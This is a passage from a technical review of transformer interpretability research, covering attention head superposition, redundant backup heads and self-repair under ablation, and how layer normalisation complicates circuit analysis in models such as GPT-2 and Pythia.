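|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Can't choose between the two names |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Perfect accuracy |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | Similar to the model above |

The single head attends about equally to the two names and raises both their scores, so each gets a probability of about 50 per cent. In the model with two heads side by side, one head does much the same, while the other raises the right name's score and lowers the wrong one's. For example, if the first head adds 1 to both scores, and the second adds 1 to the score for "Mary" and subtracts 1 from the score for "John", "Mary" ends up with 2 and "John" with 0. The real heads' roles are less distinct, because the second head also raises both scores to some extent.

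With one head in each layer, the model solves the task by composition. The first head gathers information at the repeated name, and the second head uses it. To find out how the second head uses this information, the study subtracted the first layer's output from that head's queries, keys or values. Accuracy fell by about 100 per cent for the queries, 93 per cent for the values and 27 per cent for the keys.

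These two successful models have almost the same number of paths, but explaining them involves different work. An analyst can describe the parallel heads separately and add up their effects. For the stacked heads, the analyst also has to work out what the first head writes and how the second one uses it. The study explains the parallel model in more detail, although that could reflect the author's interests, and it doesn't report how long either analysis took.

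Head size also confounds the comparison, because the parallel heads had four dimensions each and the stacked heads had eight. Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so the perfect score doesn't measure performance on new inputs.

GPT-2 Small uses a much more complicated circuit for the full task. The study suggests this is because GPT-2 had to learn many other tasks at the same time. That is plausible, but GPT-2 also has to handle real sentences, where the names can appear in many places, so the two circuits don't solve quite the same problem.

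### When several heads share a function

So far, the count has treated each head as a unit that an analyst can explain separately. But some functions may need several heads, because a single head can make unavoidable errors that a second head could correct. One such error in the one-layer models is raising the probability of "bay" after "keep … in".

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens with several conflicting patterns of this kind mixed in. When there were more patterns than heads, the models spread each pattern across at least two heads. They called this attention head superposition, by analogy with feature superposition, and warned that studying one head at a time could be misleading.

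Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) gave a different explanation, based on a simpler model with two heads. Suppose that token 1 should lead to 4, and token 2 should lead to 5, but only if token 0 appeared earlier:

- The first head looks at the current token and always raises the answer that would be right if 0 had appeared, such as 4 after 1.
- The second head looks for 0. If it finds one, it adds nothing. Otherwise it looks at the current token and cancels what the first head added.

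Together the heads compute an exact "if". Two heads can handle many patterns this way without error, so the researchers were no longer certain that "superposition" was the right word. Trained models divide the patterns between the heads, and neither head plays the same role for every pattern. An analyst who looked only at a head in the first role would wrongly conclude that the model predicts 4 after every 1.

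The forum discussion of *An OV coherent toy model of attention head superposition* presents the result as a warning: "You might just not understand the algorithm the model is implementing!" The function appeared to be spread across heads, but it was a simple algorithm in an unexpected form.

A later toy model shows something closer to superposition. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn, Olah and Tom Conerly generated data from five imaginary attention heads and trained a model to imitate them with only two. The model mixed the five functions in a regular geometric arrangement. This mixing occurred when each function copied only a little information and mostly disappeared when the functions copied a lot.

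### Shared functions in language models

Evidence from real language models is growing but still indirect. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce the attention layers of an 18-layer transformer using 100,000 features, each of which could move information with any combination of a layer's heads. When they limited each feature to one head, the network needed two to four times as many active features to reproduce the layer equally well, and the features were harder to interpret.

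Heads in different layers also showed signs of sharing functions. An autoencoder trained on heads from layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two autoencoders trained on the layers separately. Both comparisons support the idea that heads share functions, but a feature that can draw on several heads also has more freedom to fit the data.

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the 12 attention heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 narrower ones, only a few of which were active at a time. About a quarter of the narrow heads corresponded to functions that the original model spread over several heads. For example, one narrow head predicts "you" where the earlier text suggests the word will be repeated, and two of the original heads contributed almost equally to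 this function. The paper also cites an attempt to interpret the heads of GPT-2 that failed for more than 90 per cent of them.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives the most detailed example. It splits the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into simpler pieces. In one attention layer, the pieces of the query and key matrices that produce attention to the previous token have substantial weight in several heads. An analyst would normally label just one of these the previous-token head, because it puts about 60 per cent of its attention on that token. Ablating the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them. Ablating other query pieces had no visible effect.

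The heads seemed mostly to copy different information from the previous token, so they may not be redundant. A single head can carry only a limited amount of information, and using several could let the layer carry more. The researchers don't call this "superposition" because they reserve that word for a layer that carries out more functions than the number of heads it uses.

Luger and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring a behaviour to make no sense in any one head but become clear when an analyst looks at several together. In May 2026 they wrote that they had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". The previous-token behaviour probably wouldn't qualify, since a person can recognise it in each head separately. There is a fairly clear answer to whether a function uses several heads, but not to whether it is unreadable in any one of them.

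The reverse problem, one head doing several unrelated jobs, is easier to demonstrate. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that does three. It links the two halves of a year such as 1776, which the model receives as "1" and "776". It also links the parts of long words and connects line breaks to help measure the width of a line. Researchers had previously studied only its work on line breaks. Unexpectedly, the head responded strongly to years from 1000 to 1986 but not to later ones.

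Adding heads can make a model easier to reverse-engineer. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025), a model with three heads learned two regression tasks, and every head contributed to both. One head had a positive effect in one task and a negative effect in the other. According to the paper, this sharing should occur whenever a model has more than two heads but fewer than two per task. With a fourth head, each task could have had its own pair, and the model would probably have been easier to interpret despite the extra path.

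### What MLP layers add

Counting paths doesn't work for MLP layers because they aren't linear. Suppose a neuron sets negative totals to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If it receives 2 from one path and −3 from another, the total is −1 and the output is 0. If we traced each path separately, the outputs would be 2 and 0, which add up to 2. So an analyst can't find the effect of one path without knowing what the others contribute.

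The expansion still works on either side of an MLP layer. In a one-layer transformer with 12 heads, each neuron's input is a sum of 13 contributions, one from the current token and one through each head. Each neuron in the last MLP layer then raises or lowers every token's score in proportion to its activity. The analyst still has to work out separately what each neuron responds to, and in a deeper network, neurons also respond to neurons in earlier layers.

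For a single input, an analyst could note which neurons are active and treat the MLP as linear, with one path through each neuron. By this rough count, a layer with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons, as in GPT-2 Small, would have up to 13 × 3,073 = 39,949 paths, compared with 13 for the heads alone. Two such layers would have up to 1.6 billion. The analyst would also have to repeat this for any input that activates different neurons.

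Elhage and colleagues point out that many attention heads exchange information with MLPs, so an analyst who ignores the MLPs can't fully explain those heads.

Each extra layer adds neurons that share the same residual stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to one. The stream has to carry information from them to just as many neurons in the later layers. Their signals must overlap, so Elhage and colleagues expect the stream to be unusually hard to interpret directly. Methods that estimate a network's behaviour from its weights also tend to fail in deeper networks, as a later section explains.

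Researchers have since developed transcoders, which are wider layers trained to imitate an MLP with only a few neurons active at a time. A transcoder's neurons are often easier to interpret than the MLP's, but Luger and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent for attention. A transcoder neuron reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to another, whereas an attention head can compare many features at two positions at once, so even a head with a single job may have no short description.

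### Studies that change heads or layers separately

A few experiments have varied the number of heads or layers on a fixed task, but they measured how well the networks performed instead of how hard the networks were to explain. In the clearest of these, *Selective Induction Heads* (2025), each token depends on the token one, two or three places earlier, and the transformer has to work out from the sequence which distance applies.

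On this task, two-layer transformers failed with every combination of one or three heads per layer. Three layers were enough, and adding more didn't improve performance. In networks with enough layers, adding heads to the second layer brought performance closer to the best possible, up to three heads, one for each distance.

*Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* (2025) also measured performance, varying the number of heads from 1 to 32 in two-layer models on sequences with repeated five-token patterns. Zhong and colleagues came closer to measuring difficulty in their work on modular addition. They found that fewer of the deeper transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, which the Clock and Pizza algorithms both require. The known explanations were therefore less likely to fit a deeper network, but nobody measured how long it would take to find new ones.

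No study appears to have varied heads and layers separately on a fixed task and measured how much effort it took to explain the resulting networks. Researchers would also have to choose what else to hold constant. In *Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers*, the stream always had 256 dimensions. If the heads divide those dimensions between them, as is usual, going from one head to 32 shrinks each head from 256 dimensions to eight. If the network with 32 heads took longer to explain, the cause could be the number of heads or their smaller size. Keeping the heads the same size would avoid that problem, but the network with more heads would have more weights.

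## How does redundancy hide what a component does?

A network may have several attention heads that can do the same job, so ablating just one can make that head look useless. Suppose heads A and B each write 1 when the right answer is "Mary", and a later MLP adds the two numbers but caps its output at 1. Ablating either head leaves the MLP's output at 1, while ablating both reduces it to 0. An analyst who ablated one head at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

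Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this an OR gate, because either head alone is enough. They contrast it with an ADDER gate, in which the contributions add up, and an AND gate, which needs both heads.

| Gate | Both heads | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

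Ablating one head at a time reveals both heads in the ADDER and AND gates but neither in the OR gate. ACDC, which deletes connections one by one, recovers one head in the OR gate. It deletes A because the output doesn't change, then keeps B because deleting B too would change the output. If it had started with B, it would have kept A instead. Both circuits are faithful, but each leaves out half of the mechanism. Methods based on gradients, such as edge attribution patching, can miss both heads, because a small reduction in either one still leaves the total above the cap.

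To find the pair, the analyst has to ablate heads together. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 17 million sets of four. At one second per test, the pairs would take about three hours, the triples nearly six days and the sets of four more than six months. The model has far more connections than heads. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, counts 32,491, which form about 528 million pairs.

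### The circuit for indirect object identification

The best-known example of redundancy comes from indirect object identification, the task in which John and Mary go to the store, John buys flowers, and the model has to name Mary as the person he bought them for. A simple method is to find all the names, discard any that appears twice and output the one that is left. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that GPT-2 Small does roughly this:

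1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it is. Induction heads, with help from heads that look at the previous token, provide the same information by another route.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the next heads away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, which raises its score.

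Two negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, which is the opposite of what the name movers do. The whole circuit has 26 heads of seven types. The researchers found it by working backwards from the output with path patching, a kind of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen paths.

Ablating all three name movers reduced the model's margin, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", by only 5 per cent, even though these heads had raised the score for "Mary" more than any others. Eight other heads, which Wang and colleagues called backup name movers, made up most of the loss.

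Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and got a similar result. The margin fell 11 per cent, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Someone who knew nothing about the circuit would be unlikely to find this combination by trial and error, because there are about nine quadrillion ways to choose 11 heads out of 144.

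Even with the backup heads included, the circuit was incomplete. Wang and colleagues tested it by ablating the same heads in the circuit and in the full model, which should affect both equally if the circuit is complete. The effects matched for random sets of heads and for whole types, such as all the name movers. But some sets, built up one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, produced a gap of 87 per cent of the model's original margin.

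### How much of the damage do later components repair?

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed that self-repair doesn't require dropout. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout, on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated a whole layer of attention heads, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Later MLP layers, which normally lowered the top answer's score, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

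In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended this to single heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as a head's direct contribution to the correct token's score minus the drop in that score when they ablate the head. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3.

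Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, mostly in later layers, but it was partial and very uneven. When the same head was ablated, the network might make up for almost none of the lost effect on one token and more than all of it on another, so that ablation improved the prediction. Part of the repair came from layer normalisation, which the next section discusses. Rushing and Nanda also point out that partial repair is only a limited problem for finding circuits. A few heads usually matter much more than the rest, so they still stand out even if ablation understates their effect, though heads of borderline importance are easier to misclassify.

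Self-repair may be weaker in larger models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated heads that retrieve the right name in six Pythia models, removing a direct contribution of 0.5 from the margin each time. The model with 410 million parameters recovered all of it and slightly more, while the model with 12 billion was still missing 0.38. Ablation therefore measured these heads' direct contribution more accurately in the larger model, at least on this task.

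But the repair that remained was harder to trace. In the 1-billion-parameter model, one head accounted for at least 90 per cent of the positive response from backup heads, while in the largest model it took 34 heads to reach that share. Stopping those 34 heads from responding increased the damage by about 0.30, even though the net response of all the eligible heads had been only 0.07.

Self-repair isn't limited to language models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports it in an image model. The model's response depended on what the ablated part had computed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

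### Do backups switch on, or do counterweights let go?

After an ablation, a later component can seem to repair the damage when it has only stopped counteracting the ablated component. Suppose one component adds 1 to the score of the right answer, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, leaving a net gain of 0.3. If an analyst ablates the first component, the second stops subtracting, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The second component then seems to have repaired 70 per cent of the damage.

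In the circuit for indirect object identification, ablating the name movers left the two negative name movers with less to suppress. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), this accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair. The backup heads used a different mechanism.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general comes from counterweights that are active before any ablation. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers moved these neurons' signal in steps from its normal value to the value for the opposite answer, rather than just ablating them, and measured how later components responded.

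Most of the components changed steadily as the signal weakened, in nearly a straight line, whereas a backup that switches on only when the signal is lost should stay level at first and then jump. Of 81 directions in the later layers, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those supported the answer more as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the response at two others fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). In GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification, the researchers could test ten heads, and seven fitted the same pattern. They accept that another smooth curve might fit as well as a line.

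Layers also correct each other even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2, the model with the best-documented backup heads.

Rushing and Nanda suggest a different explanation. Each layer may refine the answer held in the residual stream, adding only what is missing. Later heads that could copy "Mary" would then do nothing if an early head has already copied it, but one of them would copy it if an analyst ablates the early head. This would explain why backups exist in models trained without dropout. It doesn't cover every head, since Rushing and Nanda noticed that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to have backups.

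A counterweight is easier to find than a completely idle backup because it is active in the intact network, so an analyst can look for it before ablating anything. Ahmad and colleagues could roughly predict which components would respond most strongly to ablation by comparing their weights with those of the main neurons. Gong and colleagues proved that measuring one component at a time in an intact network can't always distinguish a completely idle backup from a component that does nothing. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small are between these two cases, since they already contributed 0.57 to the margin before the ablation.

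### When gradients and ablation disagree

Redundancy can also make two measures of importance contradict each other. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers to either reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each transformer had four layers, with four heads and an MLP in each, for a total of 20 components to rank. Ye trained them on lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on longer ones.

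Ye ranked the components in two ways. The gradient ranking was based on how strongly the loss responded to small changes in a component's weights. The causal ranking was based on how much accuracy fell when Ye replaced the component's output with its average. A correlation of 1 between the rankings would mean that they were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

| Task | Networks | Average correlation | Range |
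|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing | 9 | 0.72 | 0.59 to 0.82 |
| Sorting | 10 | 0.27 | −0.18 to 0.64 |

Ye called a component a Gradient Bloat if it ranked at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation, and a Hidden Hero if it ranked at least six places lower. In the sorting networks, most Bloats were heads in the second layer, and most Heroes were heads in the last layer.

Despite their name, the Bloats were redundant rather than useless. Ablating one Bloat in a sorting network lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, whereas ablating a network's Bloats together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but that overstates the effect, because ablating several components should do more damage than ablating one even if none of them is redundant. When Ye ablated only the top two Bloats in each sorting network, accuracy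 fell by 25.4 points, about four times the 6.2 expected from adding two average single ablations.

Ablating the top two Heroes in the sorting networks lowered performance by 13.9 points, so the components with large gradients did matter as a group, and the single ablations were misleading. The Heroes mattered more in the reversing networks, where ablating two of them lowered performance by 36.4 points, compared with 10.1 for two Bloats.

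Redundancy may not fully explain why the rankings disagreed, and Ye presents the link as a hypothesis. In the sorting networks, gradients were about three times as large in the second layer as in the last, which would raise second-layer heads in the gradient ranking whether or not they were redundant. The amount of redundancy also varied between training runs. Ablating the Bloats together reduced accuracy by only 10 points in one sorting network, but from 73 per cent to zero in another.

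### How to find redundant components

Ablating a group of suspect components together, as Ye did, takes only one extra test, but the analyst has to guess which components belong in the group. Two newer methods reduce this guesswork.

Gong and colleagues start from a set of known components, such as the three name movers. They ablate every other head twice, first in the intact network and then with the known set removed, and rank the heads by how much larger the effect is the second time. In the OR gate, ablating B has no effect while A is present but lowers the total by 1 once A is gone. A useless head has no effect either time, and a head that makes its own separate contribution has the same effect both times.

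The method takes 284 evaluations of GPT-2 Small on a set of prompts, compared with 10,296 to try every pair of heads. It ranked a documented backup head above another head chosen at random 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact network. When the researchers instead removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40 per cent, worse than chance, so the ranking depended on removing the right heads and not just on disrupting the model.

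The results were weaker where nobody had already mapped the backups. In 12 tests on several types of head, the ranking correlated only weakly with how much each head repaired (an average correlation of 0.12). In eight other models, the heads the method chose filled in a circuit better than random heads did, but in three of those models, choosing the next-strongest induction heads worked better. The method also needs a correct starting set, so it can only extend a circuit that is already partly known.

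Chen and colleagues' method works without a known set. It combines ordinary ablation with the reverse procedure, in which the researcher starts with every signal corrupted and restores them one at a time. In the OR gate, restoring either head brings the total back to 1, so the procedure detects both heads. In the AND gate, restoring one head has no effect. Connections found only by restoring signals therefore belong to OR gates, those found only by ablation belong to AND gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates.

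This adds a second search but avoids testing combinations. The two searches must be equally sensitive, or the method will misclassify some connections. Real components may not behave like clean logic gates. In the language models that Chen and colleagues studied, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths for different functions that the task needed.

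### When does redundancy add to the work?

After finding a redundant component, an analyst still has to explain it. If it repeats a known mechanism, the analyst may need to do little more than confirm that. The modular addition networks that Schiffman studied added many redundant dimensions during training, but these were more copies of rotations that an analyst would already understand.

Four of the eight backup name movers closely resemble the ordinary name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the first mention of "John", and one seems to copy the subject of each clause. If working out a new mechanism took ten hours and checking a head against the known ones took one, these eight heads would add 38 hours to the analysis. They would add eight hours if they all worked like name movers, and 88 if each had its own new mechanism.

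Interchangeable heads also make it easier to predict what happens when several are missing. The three name movers and eight backups can be present or absent in 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations. If all 11 heads did the same thing, only the number remaining would matter, so there would be 12 cases. Because they differ, an analyst may need to know which heads are left and how each responds to the loss of the others.

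How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An explanation of how GPT-2 Small normally completes these sentences can leave out a backup head that contributes almost nothing until another head fails. But removing the ability requires finding every head that could take over, and explaining the whole network requires studying the backup heads anyway, since Rushing and Nanda saw them copying names in other kinds of text.

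The 34 backup heads in the largest Pythia model could add a little or a lot to an analyst's work. If they all copy names in the same way, one explanation and a check of each head might be enough. But Gupta and colleagues suggest, though they have not yet tested this, that some heads' responses may partly cancel out those of others. In that case, an analyst couldn't treat the heads as copies of one mechanism.

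## Does layer normalisation make a network harder to analyse?

Some self-repair comes from layer normalisation rather than from a backup head or a counterweight. The model applies layer normalisation before each layer and before computing its final scores. Ablating one head changes the scaling factor, which changes the effect of every other component. Because the scaling factor depends on all the components together, their contributions to a score don't simply add up, even without ablation.

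### The formula

For a vector x of d numbers, layer normalisation computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

$$\mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-\mu)^2+\varepsilon}$$

Here μ is the average of the numbers, σ is their standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β, each a list of d numbers, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), modern language models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen use a simpler version called RMSNorm, which leaves out μ and β.

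Suppose the stream has four dimensions, and the score for "Mary" is the first number after normalisation. Component A writes (1, −1, 0, 0). Component B writes only to the last two numbers, which don't directly affect this score. For simplicity, every entry of γ is 1, and β and ε are zero.

| B writes | σ | A's contribution to "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
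| (0, 0, 7, −7) | 5 | 0.2 |

A writes the same vector each time, but its contribution falls from 1 to 0.2 when B's vector becomes seven times as long. B shrinks the scores for all names by the same factor. An analyst who ablated B in the last row would see the score for "Mary" rise from 0.2 to 1.41, and might wrongly conclude that B lowers the score for "Mary" in particular.

The same thing happens at every layer. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) points out that each component affects almost every later one through the normalisation scale, even if the later one doesn't use its output. The paths that Elhage and colleagues counted are therefore not really separate.

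### What can be folded into the weights

An analyst can fold every step of the formula except the division by σ into the network's weights and biases. If γ doubles a number and the next layer multiplies it by 5, a single weight of 10 can replace both steps. Subtracting the average is a fixed matrix multiplication, and β becomes a constant that the next layer adds. No fixed weight can replace the division, because σ changes with the input. In the table, that weight would have to be 1 for one input and 0.2 for another.

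Some newer models normalise each layer's output. Patrawala and colleagues describe Gemma 2, which normalises the input as well, and OLMo 2, which normalises the output instead of the input. Both models rescale the combined output of a layer's heads before adding it to the residual stream. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) advises researchers to check for this arrangement and fold in the learned gain before working out what each head contributed.

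OLMo 2 also normalises queries and keys. Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization*, describe how this works: the network divides each query and key by its own size before comparing them. Leaving out constants, the attention score becomes

$$\frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j}{s_i\,s_j}$$

where $s_i$ is the size of the query and $s_j$ the size of the key. The matrix $W_{QK}$ no longer determines the scores on its own. The query's size affects how sharply the head focuses, while the key's size differs between positions and can change which one gets the most attention.

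### Freezing the scale

The usual workaround is to run the model once, record σ, and treat it as a constant. This makes the final score a plain sum again, so researchers can calculate each component's share, a method called direct logit attribution. In the last row of the table, this method attributes 0.2 to A and nothing to B, which correctly describes that run. But it also implies that ablating B would change nothing, when doing so would raise the score sevenfold.

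Baroni and colleagues tested how well direct logit attribution, which holds the normalisation scale σ fixed, predicts the effect of removing an attention head from GPT-2 Small. They subtracted each head's output from the final residual stream, recalculated σ, and recorded the change in the correct token's score. Direct logit attribution's estimates were off by an average of 49 per cent of the typical size of this change. Freezing σ therefore gives a poor estimate of what removing a head would do, although it is still safe for dividing up the score on one input.

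Freezing also hides components that work mainly by changing the scale. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found such neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B. Like component B, they write mostly in directions that have little direct effect on any token's score. A larger σ brings the scores closer together, which makes the model less confident without changing its top prediction. With the scale frozen, these neurons would appear to do almost nothing.

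Some methods freeze the scale only when they calculate gradients. *RelP* (2025) does this as one of several changes to attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching, and reports that the combined method is more faithful. The discarded part of the gradient can matter during training. Zhang and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer while ignoring how the size of each query affected the gradient, and its loss was 0.06 higher. They saw no clear difference once they added a learnable scale. The experiment doesn't show whether freezing the scale harms an analysis.

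### How much self-repair comes from the scale?

Rushing and Nanda worked out what happens when an analyst ablates a head that no later component reads from. If the scaling factor goes from S to S′, the score of the correct token changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct contribution. Suppose the score is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and the ablation makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. More than a third of the loss has disappeared without any other component responding.

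Ablation tends to shrink the scale because components often write in similar directions, so removing one shortens the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda checked this for a head in Pythia-160M on the tokens it contributed to most. The scale shrank on 91 per cent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. For another head, using zeros sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had supported that token. They suggest either freezing the scale during ablation or not using zeros.

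Rushing and Nanda estimated normalisation's share of self-repair by adding up the changes in the direct contributions of all later heads and MLPs, then attributing the remaining repair to the normalisation scale. They put the scale's share at about 30 per cent, but their results section gives this as a share of the head's direct contribution, while their discussion gives it as a share of the self-repair. If a head contributes 0.5 and 0.3 of that is repaired, the scale would account for 0.15 on the first reading and 0.09 on the second. They treat the figure as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement.

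The layer normalisation scale doesn't explain the backup heads in indirect object identification. When Gong and colleagues repeated their search for these heads with the scale frozen, the known backups kept about 80 per cent of their increase in importance. Other heads' increases shrank by more, which made the backups easier to find. The search ranked a backup above another head 98 per cent of the time, up from 94 per cent.

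Normalisation also doesn't fully explain why layers tend to reverse one another. A layer that reads a normalised stream can't detect the stream's overall size, and this might have caused the tendency. But Patrawala and colleagues found the same tendency in OLMo 2, and a stronger version in Gemma 2.

### Removing normalisation from trained models

A more direct test is to take normalisation out and see what becomes easier. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, did this for GPT-2 Small by replacing σ with a fixed average. Doing so everywhere at once broke the model beyond repair, so Heimersheim went one step at a time:

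1. Replace σ in front of one MLP layer, train briefly so that the model can adapt, and move on to the next.
2. Do the same for attention, treating queries and keys separately from values, which are more sensitive.
3. Replace σ in the final normalisation.
4. Remove the special constants used until then for the first token and end-of-text tokens, where σ is much larger.

Removing the normalisation took about 500 million tokens of training and two hours on one graphics processor. The best version had a loss of 3.00 on web text, compared with 2.97 for a model that had the same extra training but kept its normalisation. On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, the gap was 0.05. Heimersheim estimated that a gap of this size is like shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million.

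Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters, by adding a penalty that keeps σ similar across positions. In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) instead turned down every normalisation together. Apart from the learned gains, each one computes

$$g\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + (1-g)\,c\,(x-\mu)$$

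where c is a fixed number and g falls gradually from 1 to 0. The two methods gave similar losses on web text:

| Model | With normalisation | Removed by Baroni and colleagues | Removed by Kanavalau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.01 | 3.08 | 3.07 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.74 | 2.76 | 2.77 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.62 | 2.64 | 2.62 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.48 | 2.51 | 2.53 |

The drop in performance from removing layer normalisation doesn't grow steadily with model size, but the altered model can still fail on rare inputs. On The Pile, Baroni and colleagues' version of GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130 because it was extremely overconfident on a few sequences, though its median loss was close to the original's. The larger models also needed a lot of extra tuning, and neither team tried the method on a more recent model family.

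### Which methods improved?

Removing layer normalisation from GPT-2 Small cut the error in direct logit attribution from 49 per cent to zero. Without normalisation, there is no standard deviation σ to recalculate when a head's output is subtracted, so the head's share of the score equals the resulting change in the score.

Attribution patching was no more accurate without layer normalisation. This was surprising because Nanda had called layer normalisation "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for this method. Baroni and colleagues compared attribution patching with activation patching on 480 prompts for indirect object identification. The average error was slightly larger without normalisation, but this difference was much smaller than the variation in error between layers.

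Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error in attribution patching to the way the rest of the network responds to a patch. They treat layer normalisation as almost linear over its usual range, which fits the result from GPT-2, although they did not test this by removing normalisation. Their correction uses second derivatives to capture how a patch's effect curves as the patch gets larger. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, the correction reduced the error for the five most important components from 18 to 3 per cent with normalisation still in place.

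Removing normalisation also changes the model. In GPT-2 Medium, three neurons in the last MLP layer regulate confidence, and ablating any of them normally raises the loss. In the version without normalisation, ablating them had no effect, and the model was more confident than the original. The first token's vector was also no longer unusually long, and fewer heads put much of their attention on that token. An explanation of the altered model may therefore not apply to the original, and Heimersheim leaves open how often it would apply.

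Kanavalau and colleagues' work suggests another reason for the overconfidence. Suppose the right token scores 2 and the only other token scores 1, which gives the right token a probability of 73 per cent. Doubling both scores raises this to 88 per cent, so a model that is already right can reduce its loss just by lengthening its final vector. The final normalisation prevents this by dividing out the vector's length. Without it, scores kept growing during training unless the researchers added a penalty that held the vector near a fixed length. Baroni and colleagues' penalty made lengths more consistent but didn't set their overall level.

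Kanavalau and colleagues got the most stable results by removing every normalisation layer except the last. An analyst using that version would have simpler connections between layers, but would still need to hold the last layer's normalisation scale fixed for direct logit attribution.

### Training without normalisation from the start

Researchers often leave normalisation out of toy models, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) comes closest to testing whether this makes the models easier to analyse, because it compares small transformers trained with and without RMSNorm. The main patterns were the same in both, but on an addition task, ablation separated the components' roles more cleanly in the networks without RMSNorm.

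Larger models usually need something to keep training stable. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaces each normalisation with a function called Dynamic Tanh:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

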